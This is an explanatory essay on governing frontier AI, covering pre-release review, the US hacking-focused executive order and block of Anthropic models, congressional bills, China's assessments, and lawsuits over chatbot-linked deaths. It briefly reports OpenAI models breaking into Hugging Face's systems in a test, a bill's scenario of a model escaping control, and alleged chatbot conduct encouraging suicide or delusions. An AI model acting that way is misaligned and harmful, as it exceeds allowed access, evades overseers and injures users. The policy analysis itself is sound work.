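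An assessment at release may come too late to prevent some harm. Before the public has access to a model, an employee can misuse it, a thief can steal its weights, and the model itself can exceed its instructions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, when no release decision was due.

The three European and American laws partly cover the period before release. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out the plan, and report on safeguards and remaining risks. The researchers recommend that developers also write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. They also recommend that most signs of insider threats be reported to regulators in confidence, because publishing a company's weak points would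 help the people who pose the threat.

Developers have to use a model before they can assess it, which is a reason to start with a few staff, limited tools and close monitoring. This need doesn't justify giving a new model the company's source code and internal messages on the first day and writing the risk report two months later.

### The case for a public veto

Supporters of a public veto reply that reports alone don't stop a release. If a company honestly reports a frightening risk and launches anyway, officials may be able to do little about it. An authority with a veto doesn't share the developer's profits, and it may know things the developer doesn't, such as which foreign hackers are active and which power companies they have already broken into.

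A public authority can also hold every competitor to the same delay, so that no company gains by rushing. A cautious company that waits alone may lose customers to a careless one, so the public gets the dangerous product anyway and the cautious company has less influence over the next product.

The United States government began with voluntary agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. In May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached further testing agreements with developers.

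President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, after the limited release of Mythos Preview drew attention to AI's hacking abilities. The order directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting others, which models reach that threshold. Developers may ask whether their model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

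An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The difference is large at the industry's current pace. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release its successor in October. A 90-day review that began when GPT-6 Astra was ready would have run into December, so officials would still have been examining that model when its successor was due.

The 30 days fall before the model's planned release to the developer's first trusted partners, not its public release, so officials see the model relatively early. But if staff have been using the model for six weeks when those partners receive it, a full 30-day review will have begun about twelve days into internal use. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at faking intimate images or helping with biological weapons wouldn't qualify unless it could also break into computers.

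Section 3 of the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service notes that this voluntary arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

### The June block

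Ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing system, the government effectively took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, so Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

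The block began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* quotes Anthropic's reply that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

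Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is a strong one. A rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would have required recalling every system AISI had tested by December 2025. A sensible rule would depend on what the jailbreak lets people do, how much skill it takes, and whether they could already get the same help elsewhere.

The block also supports the case for letting the government decide. The government acted within hours, and the block showed that a hosted model can be turned off. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for Anthropic to agree would have been a serious mistake. But nobody outside the government could tell whether it was that dangerous. Newsday reports that the administration lifted the restrictions some weeks later. Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 went only to US organisations approved by the federal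 government.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed. In some ways, a company would be better off with licensing, because a licensing law normally sets out what applicants have to show and how they can appeal. The News quotes the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky, who wrote that any startup making frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government".

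Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). A company can legally refuse such a request, but may not feel free to do so when it has just seen a competitor lose two products in an evening.

### A framework that nobody can read

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but did not publish it. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

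Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's case. Protect Democracy agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objects that officials are choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. It also accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

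The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and withheld every page:

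- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model

The grounds include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them. The listed messages to companies run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

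Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train models on the answers, and attackers would learn which skills officials considered most dangerous. Thieves could also use a list of the companies with early access to work out where to look for the model. But it's hard to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing how long a review may last, what kind of organisation can become a trusted partner, how a company can appeal, or which law authorises the process.

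The secrecy may also favour large companies, because a small company can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models. These centres already hold security clearances and work under government contracts, so they could keep the sensitive parts secret. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. An extra assessor would add delay and expense,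 though less than setting up a new institution. The centres depend on government funding, so they are more independent of AI companies than of the government, but they might still catch the NSA's mistakes.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a law. Under Representative Jay Obernolte's proposed *FRONTIER Act* (text dated 22 July 2026), the developer would still normally decide whether to release a system, but the Commerce Department could stop the release in an emergency.

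The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

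This definition covers some malicious use and some failures where nobody intends harm. Like the developers' own thresholds, it leaves out most everyday harm. For example, a criminal using AI for invoice fraud at $20,000 per victim would need more than 50,000 victims to pass $1 billion, and a court might not treat those frauds as a single incident.

Under company frameworks, a developer could excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. The bill deals well with this problem by excluding information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

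The duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would publish a report before or at deployment. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. They would normally send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which would report on them at least every six months.

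A verifier would judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, rather than approve individual releases. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is loose because a company that expects its model to cure diseases can justify a great deal of danger, and its forecasts of the benefits may be as uncertain as its forecasts of the harm. The bill also lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, although better training methods could make smaller models just as dangerous.

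The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and could last 90 days, renewable on new findings. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

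These powers would reach further than the June block, but they would come with protections that Anthropic didn't have. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, state in the order what would end the restriction, and tell Congress within three days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, but an administration could still try to cite a different reason, such as export control.

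In October, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would require no licence for evaluators and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the House bill.

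The most important difference between the bills is whether a model can keep running during a dispute. The House bill stops the model first and, except for constitutional claims, lets a court review only a final order, so a mistaken official could keep a harmless product off the market for 45 days. Anthropic's bill would let the model run until a judge was persuaded to stop it, which might be too late even if the official was right. Stopping the model first is better when the risk is mass death. But 45 days is a long time to go without a judge's review, and a court could hear the government's evidence in private within a week.

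Both bills would also override some state laws. Anthropic said its own wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The U.S. House bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Lawyers would probably argue over whether "new" includes SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which already exist. States could still protect children and regulate the companies and people who use AI.

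### Assessment before launch in China

China requires assessment before launch for a much wider range of systems. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023, applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024, so assessment before launch hasn't prevented China from having an AI industry.

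A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 set numerical requirements for the assessment. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Other countries could usefully copy the last requirement, because it prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

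The same document lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values". Much of the assessment therefore protects the government from its citizens' speech, as well as citizens from harm. A public authority that can block a release will look for the harms it cares about, which may not be the ones that worry the public most.

### Delay, capture and conflict of interest

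Opponents of a public veto say that it causes delay, which also harms people. A model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them. If criminals already have something similar, a month-long review leaves hospitals and water companies without the better tool during that time. Early access for trusted partners reduces this harm, but only for those whom officials choose, and they are less likely to choose a rural hospital than a large bank.

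They also warn of capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. Large companies can afford staff to deal with officials, supply most of the experts, and benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't meet. This is a good reason to publish the criteria and to exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, but not to leave the decision with the developer, because that would give the company direct control over it.

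Governments have conflicts of interest as well. They buy AI for their armies and spies, want domestic companies to win, and may want to punish a company that has refused them something. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when the June order arrived. The dispute doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but the public can't rule that out because the government acted under no published standard.

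How a system is released should affect who decides. Officials can often let a hosted model launch and step in later if necessary, but to prevent harm from an open-weight model they have to act before its release. The American framework may have this backwards. Allen describes it as a review of certain models whose developers don't release their code, which would leave out the releases that are hardest to undo.

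Who should decide also depends on how severe the harm could be. Requiring permission for every chatbot that might give a parent bad advice would take an enormous staff and delay thousands of useful products. A developer with a legal duty to test with real parents can find most such faults itself. If a model might help someone kill thousands of people, neither the company's own judgement nor an official's unexplained judgement is enough. The authority that can stop such a model should have to publish the standard it applies, give its reasons to a judge within days, and let the model go back on sale once the developer has met the standard.

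## Who answers for foreseeable harm

An AI system can hurt people even after a company or regulator has judged it safe enough to release, and the victims may want compensation. Supporters of the product-safety view would expect the developer to pay, because it could have changed the design. People who rely on usage rules would first expect payment from the user who broke them. Supporters of capability thresholds are mostly trying to prevent disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

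A company that calls a death "misuse" implies that the user was at fault. But under US product law, a company usually remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, even if it had forbidden that use.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends too much painkiller and a child falls ill. In the United States, the family could sue the chain, the AI company or both, on several grounds.

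**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owes a legal duty. The family would have to show that a careful company would have acted differently, for instance by passing dosage questions to a pharmacist.

Under California law, a company can be strictly liable for a **defective design**, which means it can lose even if it was careful. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

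**Failure to warn** means a company didn't adequately tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" might not be enough if the chain knew the chatbot often got children's doses wrong.

The family also has to prove causation. The company's fault must have contributed to the harm, and the connection must be close enough that holding the company responsible is fair. The first requirement resembles marginal risk. If the parent had already decided on the same dose before opening the chatbot, the bad answer probably changed nothing.

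The second part is harder to prove when somebody else commits a crime. A poisoner's decision to kill comes between the chatbot's answer and the death, and a court may find that this decision breaks the chain of causation. The decision usually doesn't break the chain if the crime is the danger a careful company would have guarded against. For example, a pharmacist who leaves the drugs cabinet open in the waiting room can't escape liability by blaming the thief. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain, with exceptions such as when the defendant was responsible for the person's care.

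### Why a ban isn't enough

A company writes its own terms of use, so if a written ban were a complete defence, it could avoid all liability by forbidding every dangerous use of its product. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a US appeals court held that car makers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes, because crashes are easy to foresee. The court rejected the argument that car makers didn't have to design for crashes because nobody buys a car to crash it.

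In California, a company can use misuse as a defence only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still reduce the compensation by the user's share of the fault. The EU AI Act also relies on foreseeability, but uses it to set duties before release, whereas American courts mostly apply it after someone has suffered harm.

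### How much care is reasonable

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as a comparison of costs. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose an AI company could add a check on dosage answers for $1 million a year, and the check would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million loss to families from 5% to 2%:

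- expected loss without the check: 5% × $50 million = $2.5 million
- expected loss with the check: 2% × $50 million = $1 million
- expected loss avoided: $1.5 million

Leaving out the check is careless, because the company saves $1 million by exposing families to $1.5 million of expected harm. A second check that costs another $1 million and lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 1% would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm, so the company could reasonably leave it out.

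The first check still leaves an average loss of $1 million a year. Under negligence, the families bear that loss because the company took reasonable care, but under strict liability the company may have to pay if a court finds the product defective. Victims therefore often bring both kinds of claim.

Courts rarely have such precise figures. If the first check cut the chance only to 4%, it would avoid $500,000 in expected harm and the company would no longer be careless for skipping it, so the two sides' experts could argue for weeks over a percentage point or two. The threat of a lawsuit also works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

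### A risk assessment as evidence

A pre-release risk assessment can supply some of these figures. Suppose the pharmacy chain's records show that it tested the chatbot with parents, found dangerous answers, routed dosage questions to a pharmacist and tested again. If a child later falls ill, the records are good evidence of care. But if they show that the chain found the same dangerous answers, had a cheap remedy available and launched anyway on a manager's decision, they prove that it knew of the danger and ignored it.

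*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) concerned a Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and they counted against the company because it hadn't acted on them. The evidence also included the low cost of possible fixes. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

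### Deaths after long conversations

The best-known AI case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, that it helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

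OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT didn't cause the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

As a fallback, OpenAI also argues in a court filing quoted by Futurism that the harm, if it had any "cause", was at least partly due to the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

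Some of the five kinds of use in the filing help OpenAI more than others. "Unauthorized use" means little more than that he broke the company's rules. "Unforeseeable use" could be a complete defence, but it will be hard to prove. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help is evidence of care, but it also suggests that OpenAI expected some users to talk about suicide. The causation argument looks stronger, though a jury would have to weigh it against the full record of the conversations.

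Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They stress that he had no history of mental illness. If that is right, OpenAI can't dispute causation by pointing to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did in Raine. But it may find it easier to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger until he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts.

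In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, so that one judge could manage them (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026); the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). There were 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remains an important open question. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are product defects.

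Another chatbot maker, Character Technologies, had made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about another teenager's suicide. The company's lawyers argued that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to ideas, and that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech (quoted in George Mason University, 2026). In May 2025, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The parties settled before the court decided whether those claims were right (Mondaq).

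Even if OpenAI wins on this point, it may still face negligence claims. In suits against social media companies, a California judge ruled that the platforms weren't products but allowed negligence claims to continue. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

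### Bad medical advice

Other suits concern people who relied on ChatGPT for health advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

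These would be cases of good-faith misuse if medical advice lies outside ChatGPT's intended purpose, and of ordinary use if it doesn't. The distinction probably won't decide either case, because people will obviously ask a general-purpose chatbot about their health. The harder questions are whether a better design would have prevented the harm, and whether the patients would have made the same decisions without ChatGPT.

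### When a user attacks someone

Foreseeability is much harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. A gunman killed two men at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one of them sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT, and therefore OpenAI, "should have realized" that the suspect's messages would lead to mass casualties (*Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). According to PBS, she also alleges that the suspect asked ChatGPT when the area near the student union was busiest.

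OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also says that ChatGPT gave only factual answers that were widely available online, which is an argument from marginal risk. OpenAI is right that a question about busy times reveals almost nothing about intent, since any student might ask it. Its argument would be much weaker if the whole conversation pointed to an attack.

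The suits over Tumbler Ridge are different because the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew about the threat. A shooting in that Canadian town in February 2026 left nine people dead. Victims' families allege that OpenAI had identified the shooter as a credible threat eight months earlier and didn't tell the police (Insurance Journal, 2026). OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence. Thirty people who were present, including students and teachers, filed further complaints in September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The Canadian Press reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the shooter's chats made public (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

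If the allegation is true, OpenAI can hardly claim that violence was unforeseeable. But it could still argue that it had no legal duty to call the police, or that a call wouldn't have prevented the attack. Monitoring can therefore increase a company's liability if the company reads warnings and does nothing.

A California woman's suit about an alleged stalker also depends on what OpenAI knew and when. Her first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, the claim people usually bring against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI says it suspended his account the day it learned of the situation, while her lawyer says it had refused to act for months. In April, the judge kept the account blocked for the time being and ordered OpenAI to give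 her lawyers the chat logs, but didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable.

One federal judge has touched on foreseeability, in a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a related state case was not grounds to pause or dismiss the suit. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that the two cases might have different answers, because a failure to warn depends on the risks a company knew of, and the risk that a user will harm himself differs from the risk that he will harm someone else. The ruling was procedural, and by early December 2026 none of these cases had produced a final decision on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm.

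The chatbot cases also raise the question of immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects websites from liability for what other people post. Plaintiffs argue that it doesn't protect OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own answers. They also cite a 2025 California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Aesop Academy (2026)). The law still lets companies dispute causation and foreseeability.

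### Suits by the states

State governments are basing their cases against OpenAI more on what it told the public. Florida was the first state to sue, in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn of its dangers. Florida also accused the company of aiding mass shooters (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

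On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main allegation as OpenAI making unfounded claims that a harmful product was safe. Examples of the alleged harm include encouraging suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa separately makes a claim about testing autonomous agents, and the suits cite the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Texas has since sued under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety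 Claims*).

A claim of deception depends less on whether a particular death was foreseeable. A state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal test results and argue that the company knew its product was less safe than it claimed. This gives developers a good reason to have their testers check the marketing. As of December 2026, all of these remain allegations.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

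The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems that companies provide over the internet. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of its reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's preamble says includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. They must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after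 its release. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

The directive also helps victims get evidence. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents, although the court must protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

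Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work at all. A company that loses $20,000 to invoice fraud therefore gets nothing, and a woman humiliated by a fake nude gets nothing unless she suffers a medically recognised illness. National laws may still help them. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

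It is less clear how the directive will apply to bad advice. The directive treats software as a product, but its preamble excludes information. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The family could reply that the software produced the answer for this particular child, so the fault is in how the software works. The family's argument is better, because otherwise the directive wouldn't cover one of the most common ways a chatbot can injure someone.

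### Dividing responsibility

Most AI products have more than one maker, so courts also have to decide how much of the harm each party should pay for. Developers argue that they can't supervise every business that uses their models. Deployers reply that they can't retrain a model or inspect its data. Both say that a user who commits a crime is to blame for it. Each argument is partly right, and the pharmacy's three cases show how each party's share of the responsibility changes.

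| Harm | Developer | Deployer | User or outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent follows a wrong dose | At fault if the model gives confident answers it often gets wrong | At fault if no pharmacist checks the answers | Little or no fault, since the advice came from a pharmacy |
| A poisoner gets useful help | At fault if weak safeguards let through help that is hard to find elsewhere | At fault if it ignores clear signs of a plan | Mainly to blame, and guilty of a crime |
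| A hidden instruction exposes customers' prescriptions | At fault if it hid the model's weakness from the chain | At fault for giving the chatbot access to everyone's records | The attacker is to blame; the customers aren't |

A sensible rule is to place most of the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the parent's case, that is probably the chain, which already employs pharmacists. For a flaw that affects thousands of products built on one model, it is the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no legal way to make developers bear such costs, but victims are now asking the courts for one.

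The shares of fault also matter because many criminals have no money. Suppose a poisoning causes $4 million of medical costs and lost income and $6 million of suffering. A jury assigns 80% of the fault to the poisoner, who is penniless, and 20% to the AI company. If each party pays only its share, the victim gets $2 million. If the victim can collect everything from either of them, the AI company pays $10 million. In California negligence cases, the company can generally be liable for all the financial losses but only its share of the suffering, which comes to $5.2 million.

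The EU directive is more generous to victims. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A company is still fully liable if a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in its product, helped cause the harm, but it may owe less if the victim was partly at fault. A business that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer, so the pharmacy chain could become liable as one by retraining its chatbot.

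### Which harms companies tell investors about

If harm to other people costs a company money, the company should start to treat that harm as a business risk. Evidence on this comes from the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies must disclose "material" risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with the harm that AI systems had caused. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 of the incidents, they had filings from both before and after.

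In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and still did not disclose it in its next filing. In another 845, the company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand and continued to do so. In only 99 did it first disclose the type of risk afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media. A system failure can lead to a recall or lost customers, while the harm from disinformation is spread over so many people that usually nobody can sue.

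Fraud was an exception among the harms that might be expected to worry investors, with 42% of incidents undisclosed. In most of them, a user or a third party had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the losses, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies that hadn't disclosed the risk of fraud before an incident did so afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for all types of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies start disclosing risks once they come under pressure.

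Disclosure is improving overall. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has stayed at 96% since 2024.

The study has several limits. The incident databases depend on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. The sample excludes privately owned companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Matching by type of risk is lenient, because one vague sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure. The AI models that sorted the incidents may have made mistakes. Most importantly, the researchers observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they can't prove that liability makes companies disclose more. A company may also study disinformation carefully and decide that investors don't need to hear about it.

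### Does liability discourage honest assessment?

Because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, a company's lawyers may advise staff to discuss bad test results by telephone, or not to run a test whose result could look terrible in court. A developer might then learn less about its own system because it fears liability for what it finds. This is a serious worry, because an assessment is useful only if people can record bad results.

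One reply is that ignorance isn't a reliable defence, because negligence covers what a company should have known. A pharmacy chain that never tested its chatbot on children's doses would look careless for that reason alone. This argument works well for obvious dangers but less well for an obscure flaw that only an unusually thorough team would have found, since the victim would have to prove that a reasonable company would have looked for it.

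Lawmakers can also discourage companies from skipping risk assessments. California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of theirs, and under the EU directive, a company that withholds evidence risks a presumption against it. But a company can meet a publication requirement with a thin report, and a rule against withholding evidence covers only documents that already exist, so it can't make a company write a frank assessment.

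Lawmakers could also protect honest testing by barring victims from using a company's pre-release tests to prove negligence, as long as the company acted on what it found. US federal courts generally apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, because otherwise companies might be afraid to make them. Suppose the pharmacy chain finds that one answer in 200 is dangerous. If it then has a pharmacist check every dose, a family whose child later falls ill couldn't use the test to prove that the chain was careless. The family could still use the test if the chain launched the chatbot unchanged.
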